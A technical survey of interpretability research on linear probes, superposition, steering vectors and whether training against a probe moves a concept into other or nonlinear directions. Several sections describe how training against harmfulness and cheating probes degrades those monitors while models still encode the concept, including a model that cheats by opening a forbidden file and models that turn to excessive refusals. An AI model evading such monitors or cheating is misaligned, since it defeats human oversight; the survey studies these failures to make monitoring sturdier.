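*Steerable but Not Decodable* (Nadaf, 2026) compares what vectors can make a model do with what can be read from its activations. Nadaf computed each function vector by taking the average activation on prompts with worked examples of a task and subtracting the average on prompts without examples. Adding this vector to the residual stream can make the model perform the task, such as naming a country's capital, without any examples in the prompt. Nadaf read the answer with the logit lens, which applies the model's final normalisation and unembedding to an earlier layer. The lens succeeded on an example if the correct token was among the ten highest-scoring tokens.

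Nadaf tested steering and the lens on twelve tasks in six models (72 combinations), and counted a method as working if its accuracy exceeded 10%. Only steering worked in ten combinations, and only the lens worked in three. The gap was largest for finding the first letter of a word in the instruction-tuned Llama-3.1-8B, where steering reached 96% and the lens 4.7%.

The logit lens is a linear reader with fixed weights, so its failure resembles the failure of an old probe. Nadaf also tried a tuned lens, which first rescales and shifts each coordinate to match the final layer. The gap remained in 13 of the 14 combinations that had one in this comparison. But this lens cannot rotate the activations, so a concept could still have been linearly readable along a direction that neither lens uses.

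A small neural network with one hidden layer recovered the answers in five of the original ten combinations. For first letters in the instruction-tuned Gemma-2-9B, it reached 91%, compared with 8% for the logit lens. A control network trained on shuffled labels reached 35%, so most of the success came from the activations. Nadaf concludes that these models encoded the answers nonlinearly. However, he did not test a freely trained linear probe, which might have done equally well.

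None of the decoders passed the test in the other five combinations, three of which concern the colours of objects. In those three, the neural network's top ten guesses included the right colour more than 80% of the time, but the control did at least as well because ten guesses cover most common colours. The test therefore cannot show whether the activations contain the colour.

In the remaining two cases, first letters in the Llama-3.1-8B base model and synonyms in the instruction-tuned Mistral-7B, the neural network barely beat its control. But the tasks had only 86 and 88 word pairs, and Nadaf held back a fifth of them for testing. Many of the correct synonyms in the test set had probably never appeared as answers in training, so even a network that could read the activations well might have failed to produce them.

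These decoders also read the activations before steering, when the model might not yet have been computing the answer. Nadaf therefore applied the logit lens to the steered activations too. In the Llama base model, it still found the correct capital in at most 7.8% of cases, although steering worked. This is probably because steering counted as successful if the capital appeared anywhere in the first five generated tokens, whereas the logit lens test covered only the first. The answer cannot have bypassed the unembedding, because at the last layer the logit lens is the model's prediction of the next token. A better test would be to refit a linear probe on the steered activations at the position just before the model writes the capital.

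## How does the number of dimensions limit hiding?

Storing many concepts in one activation makes each of them harder for a linear monitor to read, but it rarely hides any of them completely. A large activation space can even make hiding harder, because nonlinear steps encode combinations of concepts in so many coordinates that a weighted sum can often recover even an XOR. Having so many coordinates also lets a probe fit meaningless labels.

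### How overlapping directions blur a reading

A d-dimensional space has room for only d mutually perpendicular directions. In superposition, a network stores more concepts than that, along directions that overlap slightly. Suppose each concept j adds a unit vector a_j to the activation when it is present (z_j = 1) and nothing when it is absent (z_j = 0). A probe for concept i with weights a_i then gives the score

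h·a_i = z_i + Σ_{j≠i} z_j (a_j·a_i)

The sum on the right is interference from the other concepts. For random unit vectors, each overlap a_j·a_i has mean zero and standard deviation 1/√d, which is about 0.016 in 4,096 dimensions. The overlaps differ in sign and partly cancel, so k active concepts produce interference of order √(k/d) (Li, Jiang and colleagues, 2026, *The Ball and the Box*). With 50 active concepts, the interference is about 0.11.

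The score is therefore close to 1 when the concept is present and close to 0 when it is absent. A threshold of 0.5 lies about 4.5 standard deviations from either value, so one probe raises roughly three false alarms per million inputs. If the model stores a million concepts and each has its own probe, about three probes give a false alarm on each input, on average. Because absent concepts vastly outnumber present ones, raising the threshold to 0.65 cuts the expected total of false alarms and misses to about 0.04 per input.

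### How many concepts can linear probes read?

*How Many Features Can a Language Model Store* proves bounds for a much stricter requirement. Concepts again add up linearly, with strengths between −1 and 1, and at most k of the m concepts are active at once. Each linear probe must read its concept's strength to within ε for every permitted combination. For a fixed ε, on the order of k² log m dimensions are enough. If m is larger than 5k³/ε², at least on the order of (k²/log k) log(m/k) dimensions are necessary for any choice of directions and probes. A lower bound of the same order holds for yes-or-no concepts and probes with thresholds if k is below √m.

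The k² comes from allowing for the worst case, in which all k overlaps have the same sign. If every overlap is smaller than ε/k, even these add up to less than ε. The number of dimensions needed grows as the inverse square of the largest overlap allowed, so making that overlap k times smaller takes k² times as many dimensions. For the lower bound, the paper shows that with too few dimensions, some probe must overlap by more than ε/k with at least 2k other concepts. At least k of these overlaps have the same sign, so activating those concepts together shifts the probe's reading by more than ε.

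Li and colleagues instead study typical inputs, where the directions and the k active concepts are chosen at random. The table compares the requirements for 50 active concepts out of a million, using natural logarithms. The formulas for typical inputs hold in the limit of large k and m, so their values are approximate.

| Reader | Inputs covered | Dimensions | 50 active out of a million |
|---|---|---|---|
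| One linear probe per concept | Every combination | Order k² log m | About 550,000 with random directions and ε = ½ |
| One linear probe per concept | Typical combinations | k(√(2 log k) + √(2 log(m−k)))² | About 3,200 |
| Sparse nonlinear recovery | Every combination | Order k log(m/k) | Depends on the constant |
| Sparse nonlinear recovery | Typical combinations | About 2k log(m/k) | About 1,000 |

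Sparse recovery searches all the sets of strengths that would produce the observed activation and picks the one with the smallest total absolute value. This nonlinear search recovers every strength exactly, so a nonlinear reader could recover concepts that linear probes misread. In 4,096 dimensions, linear probes can read a typical combination of 50 active concepts out of a million, but the argument about overlaps guarantees correct readings for every combination only when at most four concepts are active.

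These bounds assume that the concepts add up linearly. Li and colleagues describe a nonlinear code that needs only 2k dimensions, however many concepts there are. With one active concept, numbered l, the activation is (l, l²), a point on a parabola. The probe for concept i computes

l² − 2il + i² = (i − l)²

which is 0 if concept i is the active one and at least 1 otherwise. For fixed i this is a weighted sum of l and l² plus a constant, so a linear probe can identify every concept exactly. But with a million concepts, l² reaches 10¹² while the gap between "present" and "absent" can be as small as 1. A 16-bit number cannot hold that much precision, so the code would fail in a real network.

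### Can crowding hide a concept?

Concept i is linearly guarded only if the mean activation is the same with and without it. If the other concepts occur independently of i, the two means differ by exactly a_i, so some linear probe beats a constant guess. Crowding the activation with other concepts reduces the linear V-information about i but cannot bring it to zero. It would reach zero only if concepts that tend to occur with i cancelled a_i exactly, which random overlaps do not do.

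Interference also grows slowly as more concepts become active. Even if 4,096 concepts were active at once in 4,096 dimensions, the interference would have a standard deviation of 1 and the probe an AUROC of 0.76. A faint concept is harder to detect. If it adds a vector of length 0.1 while 50 others add unit vectors, its probe has an AUROC of about 0.74. A monitor can offset some of the interference by averaging its scores over tokens. Over 100 tokens with independent interference, the noise falls tenfold and the AUROC rises to nearly 1.

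Interference on a single input can be much worse than average. Among a million random directions in 4,096 dimensions, the 50 most opposed to a_i would together contribute about −3.2, so the probe would score a present concept at about −2.2. In such cases, interference grows in proportion to k instead of √k. Random inputs almost never contain such a set, but the concepts in real text do not occur at random, so the figures for typical inputs are not guaranteed to hold.

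The choice of probe can matter more than crowding. *How Many Features Can a Language Model Store* shows that the direction in which a network writes a concept can be almost perpendicular to the best direction for reading it. Suppose each concept vector is the sum of its own unit vector and a unit vector that all concepts share. The difference-of-means probe includes the shared part, so its score rises with the number of active concepts. If that number has a standard deviation of 7, the probe's AUROC is only about 0.58, while a probe that leaves out the shared part is almost perfect. The writing and reading directions have to nearly coincide only if the concept vectors and the probe weights all have length close to 1.

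### Crowding limits the network too

A neuron in the next layer also begins with a weighted sum, so it is subject to the same interference as a monitor. *Mathematical Models of Computation in Superposition* (Hänni, Mendel and colleagues, 2024) distinguishes two kinds of linear readability. A concept is linearly separable if some threshold on a linear reading divides the inputs that have it from those that don't, however narrow the gap. A stronger condition requires the reading to be within a small error ε of 1 on every input that has the concept and of 0 on every other input. If two concepts meet the stronger condition, two neurons are enough to make their AND and their OR linearly readable. If they are only separable, there may be no MLP layer after which a linear probe can separate the AND. A concept stored with a tiny margin would therefore be hard for the network to use in later computation.

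Combinations of concepts, such as a question about explosives together with an intent to harm, are also noisier to read directly than single concepts. To detect the AND of two concepts, a monitor's probe can add their two directions and set its threshold at 1.5. With 50 active concepts in 4,096 dimensions, the interference in the resulting score is about 0.16. The probe then raises a false alarm on about 7 in 10,000 inputs that contain just one of the two concepts, compared with 3 in a million for a single-concept probe.

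Noise also builds up when a network computes over many layers. To limit this, Hänni and colleagues alternate layers that compute ANDs with layers that reduce the interference. If at most s concepts are active at each step, a network with a width of about m^(2/3) s², ignoring logarithmic factors, can emulate circuits of m parallel yes-or-no gates on all but a negligible fraction of inputs.

Adler and Shavit (2024) prove in *On the Complexity of Neural Computation in Superposition* that n neurons can compute at most on the order of n²/log n output features. This bound assumes square weight matrices, a constant number of bits per parameter and outputs in a specified order. It allows errors on some inputs and holds even when only two inputs are active at a time. The proof relies on the fact that a network that can be set to compute any function in a family needs enough parameters to specify which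 one. There are m! ways to reorder m concepts, so the parameters must hold at least log₂ m! bits. By this count, one 4,096 × 4,096 matrix of 16-bit weights cannot specify an arbitrary reordering of more than about 12 million concepts.

Storing features without computing on them has no such limit, since n neurons can represent exponentially many sparse features. Adler and Shavit also give an error-free construction that computes m′ chosen ANDs with on the order of √m′ log m′ neurons, if the number of active inputs stays constant. The number of neurons it needs grows exponentially with the number of active inputs. Their results limit how many chosen concepts a layer can compute, but the layer may make many more concepts readable as a by-product.

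### How many labellings can a linear probe fit?

Cover's counting theorem of 1965 gives the number of ways to label N points that a linear classifier can separate. Let n be the number of adjustable weights, which is d for a probe without a constant and d + 1 for one with a constant. If the points are in general position (for a probe with a constant, no d + 1 of them lie on one flat surface), the number is

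C(N, n) = 2 Σ_{i=0}^{n−1} (N−1 choose i)

The proof adds one point at a time. Every separable labelling of the old points extends to the new point in at least one way. It extends in both ways exactly when some separating surface can pass through the new point. That requirement uses up one adjustable weight, so the number of such labellings is C(N, n − 1), and therefore

C(N + 1, n) = C(N, n) + C(N, n − 1)

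A probe with three weights can produce C(4, 3) = 2(1 + 3 + 3) = 14 of the 16 possible labellings of a square's four corners. The other two are the XOR labelling, Z = ab, and its reverse.

The fraction of labellings that a probe can separate, C(N, n)/2^N, equals the chance that N − 1 fair coin tosses produce fewer than n heads. This fraction is 1 for N ≤ n and exactly one half for N = 2n, so a probe without a constant can separate half of all labellings of 2d points. The fraction falls sharply around N = 2n. In 4,096 dimensions, a probe with a constant can separate nearly every labelling of 7,500 points, half of the labellings of 8,194 points, and fewer than one in 10¹⁶ of the labellings of 9,000 points.

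### Why random neurons expose products

Adding coordinates raises n, but only if the new coordinates are not weighted sums of the old ones. A nonlinear neuron meets this condition. Take a neuron that computes ReLU(w₁a + w₂b) from two signs a and b, with random weights. On the four corners, its output equals

½ [w₁a + w₂b + max(|w₁|, |w₂|) ± min(|w₁|, |w₂|) ab]

with a plus sign if w₁ and w₂ have the same sign and a minus sign otherwise. The output contains the product ab unless one of the weights is zero. A linear probe that also sees a and b can subtract the other terms and recover the product exactly. One random neuron thus raises the number of separable labellings from 14 to all 16.

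In a real layer, other active concepts also feed into the neuron and add noise. A probe can average this noise out over many neurons. Hänni and colleagues prove that a single layer of random ReLU neurons makes the AND of every pair of inputs linearly readable with an error below ε. The number of neurons has to be about 1/ε², ignoring logarithmic factors, and only a fixed number of inputs may be active at once. To read one AND, the probe gives a positive weight to neurons whose weights on the two inputs have the same sign and a negative weight to the rest. XORs follow, because for values of 0 and 1

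a XOR b = a + b − 2(a AND b)

A concept stored only as the product of two linearly readable signs may therefore become visible by accident after the next nonlinear step. Products of many signs are much harder to expose this way.

### XORs in a language model

Marks (2024), in *What's up with LLMs representing XORs of arbitrary features*, tested whether language models represent such combinations, expecting that they would not. The prompts were statements about which country a city is in. Half began with "Alice:" and half with "Bob:", and half contained the word "not". The XOR of these two properties is true when a statement begins with "Alice:" or contains "not", but not both. The model has no obvious use for this XOR, yet linear probes on the activations of LLaMA-2-13B classified it almost perfectly on held-out statements. The same was true of the other pairs of properties Marks tried.

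Others had less success finding XORs. One person who replied to Marks tested a different model on product reviews, using the XOR of the review's sentiment and whether its prefix was "Alice" or "Bob". Probes exceeded 90% accuracy on each property but reached at most 75% on the XOR, though the commenter described these results as low-confidence. A linear rule can reach 75% on any XOR, as in the four-point example, so this result is not evidence of an XOR direction. Another commenter found probe accuracy above 75% in the small model Pythia-70m, but only at the last layer and at one stage of training.

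Hänni and colleagues suggest that random mixing, as in their theorem, could explain Marks's result. Marks had tested a similar idea by shuffling the weights within LLaMA-2-13B's parameters. Probes could still read the prefix and the word "not", but their accuracy on the XOR of the two did not exceed the 75% baseline. This suggests that training contributes to the effect, though it does not contradict the theorem, which assumes sparse inputs and enough neurons.

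One of the replies proposed that the model computes each property slightly differently depending on the other. For example, an attention head that copies both properties divides its attention between them, so it copies less of each when both are present. The activation then contains a small term that depends on the combination, which a probe can find. If so, the XOR should be much weaker than the properties. Marks's plots fit this, since the prefix and the negation appeared among the three directions of greatest variance and their XOR only among the seventh to tenth.

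A faint XOR can also disturb a monitor. Let a be the concept, and let b be another property that is always −1 in the training data. Suppose the activation contains a and r·ab as separate coordinates. In training, ab equals −a, so the difference-of-means probe has weights proportional to (1, −r). Its score is

a(1 − r²b)

which is (1 + r²)a in training but (1 − r²)a when b is +1. If the XOR is as strong as the concept (r = 1), the probe is useless on the new data. With r = ½, it still has the right sign, but the scores shrink from ±1.25 to ±0.75, which could put them on the wrong side of a threshold. Marks found that a probe for truth trained on statements with one name worked on those with the other, but transferred less well between plain and negated statements.

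### Held-out data and control tasks

A probe on 4,096-dimensional activations can generally fit any labels on 2,000 examples, so only accuracy on held-out examples counts. If the labels are random and independent, that accuracy will be close to 50%.

The split into training and test data can also distort a probe's accuracy. On the shuffled network, some of Marks's probes scored well below 50% on held-out statements. Marks trained them on 80% of 3,000 statements, using 5,120-dimensional activations. Over the whole set, truth was unrelated to the country named, so if true statements about India were overrepresented in the training data, they were underrepresented in the test data. A probe that had learned to associate India with truth then did worse than chance. This error lowers held-out accuracy, so it cannot explain the near-perfect results for XORs in the trained model.

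Held-out data can also reward memorisation if the same words or phrases occur on both sides of the split. In 2019, Hewitt and Liang designed a check for this case, which they called a control task. They gave each word in the vocabulary a random label and kept that label the same wherever the word appeared. A probe can succeed only by memorising each word's label, but it can still succeed on held-out sentences because the words recur. For a monitor trained on prompts written from templates, a similar control would give each template a random label. Holding out whole templates is a further check.

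### Readers without limits

A reader with enough nonlinear features can fit almost anything, and intervening on the network does not by itself solve this problem. To test whether a network implements an algorithm, researchers often map its activations to the algorithm's variables, change a variable through the map, and check whether the network's output changes as the algorithm predicts. Most studies that use this approach, called causal abstraction, use linear maps.

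Sutter, Minder and colleagues (2025), in *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma*, prove that, under assumptions they consider reasonable, any neural network can be mapped to any algorithm if the map can be arbitrarily complex, so finding such a map reveals nothing about the network. Restricting the maps to linear ones avoids this problem but assumes that the network stores its variables linearly. Without that assumption, researchers have no principled way to decide how much complexity a more accurate map is worth. Successful interventions through a powerful nonlinear map are therefore weak evidence that a concept is hidden in the network in nonlinear form.

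## When training pushes against a probe, does the concept move to another direction?

The concept often does move to another direction. If using a concept lowers a network's error and training penalises only one direction, gradient descent can encode the concept along another, where a refitted linear probe still detects it. In experiments on language models, refitted linear probes recovered nearly everything the original probes had lost. But a concept's direction can also change a lot without affecting the old probe, and in one image model, training removed the concept from the layer entirely.

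### A failed adversary and a new classifier

An early case comes from fairness research. In *Adversarial Removal of Demographic Attributes from Text Data*, Elazar and Goldberg (2018) trained a network to tell happy tweets from sad ones without encoding the author's race, using dialect as a proxy for race. An encoder turned each tweet into a vector, from which one classifier predicted sentiment and a second, the adversary, predicted race. As the adversary learned to predict race, the encoder learned to increase the adversary's error. Half of the tweets came from each group, so chance accuracy was 50%.

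After 50 passes through the data, the adversary was right 49.0% of the time, which is about chance. Elazar and Goldberg then kept the encoder fixed and trained a new classifier with the same architecture on the same tweets. It reached 56.0%, compared with 64.5% for an encoder trained without an adversary, so adversarial training had removed only a little over half of the leak. On tweets not used in the adversarial training, the new classifier reached 59.7%.

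The same thing happened when the main task was to predict whether a tweet mentioned another user. The adversaries' accuracy was again close to 50%, but new classifiers predicted race with 63.1% accuracy, gender with 58.5% and age with 57.3%. Larger adversaries, a heavier weight on the adversary's error and groups of up to five adversaries reduced the leak in some settings but never eliminated it.

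An adversary's failure to detect a concept shows only that its current weights can't detect it. The new classifier may have done better because it could train on fixed vectors, while the adversary had to learn from vectors that kept changing. Both were neural networks with a hidden layer, so the experiment shows that the vectors still held information the adversary missed, but not that this information moved to a new linear direction.

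### Why gradient descent rebuilds a concept at once

Fel and colleagues explain such moves with a two-layer linear network. Its first layer writes each input feature xⱼ along a vector uⱼ and the concept Z along a vector v, so the activation is

h = x₁u₁ + … + x_p u_p + Zv

The second layer applies weights w to the activation h. After the network has learned a task for which Z is useful, a fixed projection P removes the direction of v from h. The output becomes ŷ = w·Ph, and training continues. This projection is the limiting case of a strong penalty on that direction.

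Let e be the derivative of the loss with respect to the output. For half the squared error, e is simply ŷ − y. Proposition 1 of the paper gives the rates at which gradient descent then changes the weights:

dw/dt = −P E[e h]

duⱼ/dt = −E[e xⱼ] Pw

dv/dt = −E[e Z] Pw

None of these changes has a component along the removed direction, because P deletes it. The old encoding of Z therefore does not change, while v grows along Pw, the direction through which the output already depends on the other features.

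This growth does not require any trace of the concept to survive the projection. Its rate is the product of Pw and E[eZ], and neither is zero after a perfect removal. Pw is nonzero because the output uses it to read the other features. E[eZ], which measures how closely the error follows the concept, is zero in a fully trained network but becomes nonzero as soon as the projection takes Z out of the prediction.

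Suppose Z has variance 1, is independent of the other features, and had coefficient β in the output. Under squared error, E[eZ] is −β right after the removal, and the first gradient step of size η restores ηβ‖Pw‖² of the lost coefficient. If Z does not help with the task, β is zero and training restores nothing.

For example, suppose the correct output is x + Z, where x and Z are independent with variance 1. The network writes x in the first coordinate and Z in the second, then adds them. Deleting the second coordinate reduces the output to x, so the error e is −Z. Then Pw = (1, 0) and E[eZ] = −1, so a step of size 0.01 changes v from (0, 1) to (0.01, 1). The first coordinate now holds x + 0.01Z, and the output depends on the concept again.

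The concept now shares a direction with a feature that the task needs, so removing it again also damages that feature. Fel and colleagues observed this in a small residual network with nonlinear layers, using five random seeds. Within 100 steps of a fixed projection, a linear probe could again read the concept perfectly, and the network's accuracy returned to the best possible value of 79%. A second projection, fitted during the first 1,000 steps, reduced accuracy to between 42% and 56%, below the 61% that a network ignoring the concept could have reached.

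How much the network comes to rely on the concept again depends on how long training lasts and on whether other features can substitute for it. Let ρ be the correlation between Z and the best linear substitute. In a simplified version of the linear model, the network first puts weight on both Z and the substitute, at a rate proportional to 1 + ρ, then shifts weight from the substitute back to Z, at a slower rate proportional to 1 − ρ. If ρ = 0.95 and training stops between these two phases, only 2% of the loss that the projection added remains, but the network relies on Z only 53% as much as it did before the projection. Without a substitute, the network would have to regain 86% of its original reliance on Z to recover as much of the loss. A short fine-tuning run may therefore leave the network less reliant on a concept, while a longer run would restore that reliance.

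### Bird backgrounds

Fel and colleagues looked for the same effect in DINOv2, a vision model that they trained to distinguish landbirds from waterbirds. In all 2,066 training images, landbirds appeared on land and waterbirds on water, so either the bird or the background was enough to predict the label. The test images showed both types of bird on both backgrounds. After ordinary training, accuracy on the worst of the four combinations of bird and background was 51.6%.

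They found the background's direction by taking 64 other birds, each shown on both backgrounds, and subtracting the average activation on land from the average on water. One of their penalties was the squared rate at which the model's class score changes as the activation moves along this direction. This penalty discourages the model from using the background but does not directly require the background to disappear from the activation.

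When the penalty stayed on the original direction, accuracy on the worst combination rose, but the difference between the background means rotated away from that direction. Without a penalty, the difference barely rotated. This rotation is the re-encoding that the linear analysis predicts.

Recomputing the penalised direction often enough during training counters re-encoding. The difference between the means shrank sharply after each recomputation, but with longer intervals it could grow again before the next. When the direction was recomputed every 50 steps, worst-case accuracy rose from about 85% to 95%. The right interval depends on the learning rate and on how much the model could lower its loss by using the background.

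### Sycophancy

In a language model, the concept moved only partly. OLMo-3-7B becomes more sycophantic during direct preference optimisation (DPO), which trains it on pairs of preferred and rejected answers. After DPO, it abandons its answers to factual questions more often when a user objects. Fel and colleagues computed a sycophancy direction at layer 17 and penalised the model for relying on it to prefer one answer over the other. With this penalty, sycophancy stayed close to its level before DPO, and the model kept DPO's gains on general benchmarks.

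They then tested whether probes could still tell replies that gave in to the user from replies that held firm. The AUROC of the original difference-of-means probe fell from 0.981 to 0.931, while a freely trained linear probe separated the replies perfectly throughout. In the first training steps, the difference between the means gained a component perpendicular to the original direction. This component then levelled off and remained smaller than the one along the original direction.

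The perfect score is weaker evidence than it looks, because a probe could succeed by recognising the wording. All the replies came from the same ten templates, such as "I stand corrected" for giving in and "I stand by my answer" for holding firm.

The weight changes also fit the theory. Residual connections carry the push to rebuild a concept to every block before the projection. Fel and colleagues copied groups of five consecutive blocks from the penalised model into the model trained with ordinary DPO. Groups ending at the penalised layer or just after it produced about three quarters of the reduction in sycophancy, whereas copying single blocks from after that layer produced none.

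### Harmful answers

The original probe lost much more when training lowered its score directly. In *Alignment via Training Against Probes Without Losing Monitorability*, Libon and colleagues (2026) used a harmfulness probe as a training signal for two language models that comply with harmful requests: Mistral-7B and a version of Llama-3-8B without its tendency to refuse. At each step, the models answered harmful and harmless prompts, and training penalised every answer token whose probe score at layer 19 was above −1. Another loss term kept the models close to their original behaviour on ordinary prompts.

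When Libon and colleagues trained a model against a fixed probe, the penalty fell to zero, but the answers to harmful requests still scored above 0.40 on a harmfulness scale from 0 to 1. The activations for harmful and harmless answers had shifted together to the safe side of the threshold. This shift was enough to satisfy the penalty, which applies to all answers and does not require the model to treat harmful ones differently. When they instead kept updating the probe, its weights rotated by up to about 90°, and the answers became much less harmful.

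After each type of training, a new linear probe could still separate harmful from safe answers, with an AUROC of 0.84 to 0.90, compared with 0.88 and 0.89 for the models before this training. But these probes may partly detect the topic rather than harmfulness. For example, one trained model answered a dangerous request with a harmless recipe, and the new probe gave its highest scores to the word "bomb".

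Fel and colleagues found that the original probe also ranked answers less accurately after training, so correcting its threshold would not have fully repaired the monitor. They repeated the training on both models and measured the probes on 1,000 held-out answers from a fixed dataset. Within 50 updates, the original probe's AUROC fell from 0.87 to between 0.58 and 0.64, whether or not training had updated the probe. Shifting both classes by the same amount would not have changed the AUROC. A refitted linear probe reached 0.84 to 0.86.

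After 400 updates on Mistral, the original probe's AUROC had fallen to 0.30, but refitted linear probes still reached 0.83 to 0.87 across the layers. A small neural network scored only 0.02 to 0.04 higher than the refitted probes, and the gap was about the same in a model trained without the penalty. The original probe's failure therefore came almost entirely from a change in the linear encoding.

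Although the penalty acted at layer 19, probes fitted before training lost accuracy from about layer 6 onwards, so moving the old monitor to another layer would not have helped much. Training changes the earlier layers too because the gradient passes back through them.

Each of these configurations ran with a single random seed, so the exact figures could differ in another run. Because the held-out answers were also written in advance, the refitted probes show only that the trained models still distinguish harmful text from safe text. This is not quite the same as detecting a model's own attempts to give harmful answers.

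### Why a rotated direction need not break a probe

If a concept varies independently of everything else, it changes the activation along δ, the difference between the class means. But the linear probe with the lowest squared error has weights proportional to Σ⁻¹δ, as in the LEACE formula for two classes. These weights differ in direction from δ because they put less weight on directions in which the activation varies more for other reasons.

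An old probe w still separates the class averages as long as w·δ, where δ is the difference between those averages, stays large compared with the spread of the probe's scores. Suppose w = (1, 0) and training changes δ from (1, 0) to (1, 1.2). This turns δ by about 50°, but w·δ is still 1. If the spread of the first coordinate is also unchanged, the probe detects the concept as well as before.

A small rotation can do much more damage. If w = (0.1, 1) and δ = (1, 0), turning δ by less than 6°, to (1, −0.1), makes w·δ zero. Such weights can be the best choice when most of the unrelated variation lies almost parallel to δ.

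In the harmfulness runs, one method that used harmfulness scores only as a reward rotated the difference between the means by about 50° in Mistral, yet the original probe's AUROC was still 0.84. Training through the probe didn't rotate it much more, by up to 62° in Mistral and 58° in Llama, but the original probe largely failed. The angle alone is therefore weak evidence of whether a deployed monitor still works.

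The distinction also matters for choosing which direction to penalise. A concept has no effect on a linear output layer only if the layer's weights are perpendicular to δ. If they are perpendicular to the probe's weights instead, the output can still depend on δ. In the bird experiment with DINOv2's weights fixed, accuracy on the worst combination was about 90% when the difference-of-means direction was penalised, compared with about 80% for a trained probe's direction.

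Someone who deletes a probe's direction and finds the concept still present may mistake a failed removal for re-encoding. In Fel and colleagues' small residual network, after the direction of a least-squares probe was projected out, a new linear probe could still read the concept perfectly, and task accuracy did not change. Since no accuracy was lost, there was no pressure to move the concept to another direction.

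### Gradients through the probe and scores used as rewards

The harm to the original probe depends on how its score enters training. Suppose a model with parameters θ writes a text y with probability p(y), and a probe on the model's own activations gives that text a score s(y). The gradient of the average score has two parts:

∇E[s(y)] = E[s(y) ∇log p(y)] + E[∇s(y)]

Descending the first part of the gradient makes high-scoring texts less likely. Descending the second part changes the activations that the probe reads, which lowers the score of a text the model has already written. If training uses the score only as a reward, as reinforcement learning normally does, the gradient doesn't include the second part. The activations can still change, because the same weights produce both the text and the activations, but training does not push them directly towards lower scores.

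In the harmfulness experiment, the original probe kept an AUROC of 0.84 to 0.86 when training used its score as a reward, compared with 0.87 in a model trained without a harmfulness penalty. Fel and colleagues also isolated the second part of the gradient by adding the direct penalty on the activations to a method that changed the model only through its token probabilities. This lowered the original probe's AUROC from 0.82 to 0.67 in Mistral and from 0.84 to 0.74 in Llama.

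Another experiment, run with three random seeds, gave a similar result. Qwen3.5-9B had to combine numbers to reach a target, and could cheat by opening a file it was instructed not to read. Ordinary reinforcement learning raised the share of attempts in which it opened the file from about 15% to 100%. Every method that penalised the score of an internal probe nearly eliminated the cheating.

When gradients passed through the probe, its balanced accuracy at recognising the forbidden action fell from 0.98 to 0.57 after 150 updates. When the probe's score was used only as a reward, its accuracy fell to between 0.87 and 0.90. A refitted linear probe reached 0.97 to 0.98 in every case. Part of the original probe's loss of accuracy could come from all its scores shifting together.

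Training still puts pressure on the monitor when the score is used only as a reward. Libon and colleagues, summarising work by Cundy and Gleave (2025) and Taufeeque and colleagues (2026), write that training on a probe's feedback can lead to evasion instead of better behaviour, depending on the detector, the training algorithm and the regularisation.

One safeguard is to compute the probe's score on a frozen copy of the original model as it reads the current model's text. Training then cannot change how the copy processes text, but it can still teach the current model to write text that exploits the score. In long harmfulness runs with such a copy, the original probe still had an AUROC of 0.85 on Mistral and 0.86 on Llama. However, the models began to answer harmful prompts with long moralising passages or strings of refusals, and Mistral answered only 40% of safe prompts that sounded dangerous,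 while Llama answered 58%.

### When training removes the concept

Training can also satisfy a penalty by removing the concept from the layer. In the bird experiment, this depended on the formula. Let g be the rate at which the class score changes as the activation moves along the background direction v. The penalty described above is g². A second penalty multiplies g by the activation's component along v before squaring:

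[g (h·v)]²

This penalty is zero if the class score does not respond to v or if the activation has no component along v. The earlier layers control that component directly, so training can lower the penalty by making them encode less of the background in the activation. Because Fel and colleagues recomputed v during training, moving the background to a new direction could not keep the penalty low for long.

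Both penalties raised accuracy on the worst combination to at least 93%. With the first penalty at the last layer, the original background probe kept an AUROC close to 1, so the model still encoded the background but had largely stopped using it to classify birds. With the second, the average activations for land and water merged within each bird class. The original probe fell to about chance and a refitted nonlinear probe also failed, so the layer apparently no longer encoded the background.

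One nonlinear probe's failure would not normally be enough to show that background information was erased, but the evidence is stronger here because only a small classifier follows the penalised layer. Fel and colleagues argue that their probe was more powerful than this classifier, so the classifier would also be unable to extract any background information that the probe could not.

The removal of the background shows up only on the balanced test images. In the training images, landbirds always appeared on land and waterbirds on water, so any activation that separated the two kinds of bird also separated the backgrounds. In the test images, each kind of bird appeared on both backgrounds, so the model could drop the background without losing information about the bird. If bird and background were correlated in the test images, Zhao and Gordon's bound implies that erasing the background completely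 would force some errors in classifying the birds.

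## Can the concept move into a nonlinear code, and do later layers turn it back?

Both can happen. When Fel and colleagues trained a small network while repeatedly erasing a concept, the network came to rely on a nonlinear encoding that linear probes could hardly read. After LEACE erased the image background at one layer of the vision model DINOv2, linear probes could not read it there, but they could again within two layers. The same researchers found little sign of nonlinear codes in language models, and they mention only as a possibility that a concept could spread across layers or tokens.

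### A background that disappears for two layers

Fel and colleagues applied LEACE at block 9 of DINOv2 while training the whole model to tell landbirds from waterbirds. At that layer, the original background probe had an AUROC of 0.44, and a refitted linear probe reached 0.59. Nonlinear probes stayed above 0.98, including one fitted before training.

LEACE gives images with land and water backgrounds the same average activation, so linear probes have little left to read. (The refitted probe may have scored above 0.5 because the guarantee covers only the data used to fit the eraser.) But the two classes still had different covariance matrices, which describe how the coordinates vary together. LEACE multiplies every activation by the same matrix P, whatever its class. If the class covariances were Σ₁ and Σ₀, their difference becomes

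P(Σ₁ − Σ₀)Pᵀ

For a yes-or-no concept, P removes only one dimension, so most of the difference can survive.

For example, let Z be +1 for water and −1 for land, and let c be a feature of the bird that is symmetric around zero and independent of Z. Suppose the activation contains c and the product g = Zc. Both c and g average zero in each class. Since g equals c for water and −c for land, the water images lie on a rising diagonal and the land images on a falling one. This is the four-point example with graded values. In DINOv2, the classes are clouds with different orientations, and a nonlinear probe using only the two directions of greatest variance reached an AUROC of 0.842.

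A few ReLU neurons can turn this code back into a linear one. They can compute

|c + g| − |c − g|

which is 2|c| for water and −2|c| for land. The class averages now differ, so a linear probe works again. In DINOv2, both the refitted linear probes and the original probes for the later layers recovered within two layers.

These scores do not show that training moved the background into the covariances, as Fel and colleagues describe. The covariances may have differed all along, in which case LEACE removed the linear copy and left the one in the covariances. The scores also do not show which component restored the linear form. Attention could also have brought the background back from other parts of the image, if the erasure did not cover them.

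The model's behaviour suggests that later layers still used the background. On the worst combination of bird and background, LEACE and two other erasure methods applied at block 9 gave lower accuracy than the penalties on using the background, which reached 85.9% to 93.8%. The penalties also kept the original probe's AUROC at 0.98 or above.

### How one neuron stores a concept as a product

Take a neuron that computes ReLU(a + b), where a is a feature the task needs and b is the concept, here a number that can be positive or negative. The output splits into a part that stays the same when b changes sign and a part that reverses:

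ReLU(a + b) = ½[a + max(|a|, |b|)] + ½[b + m]

m = ab / max(|a|, |b|)

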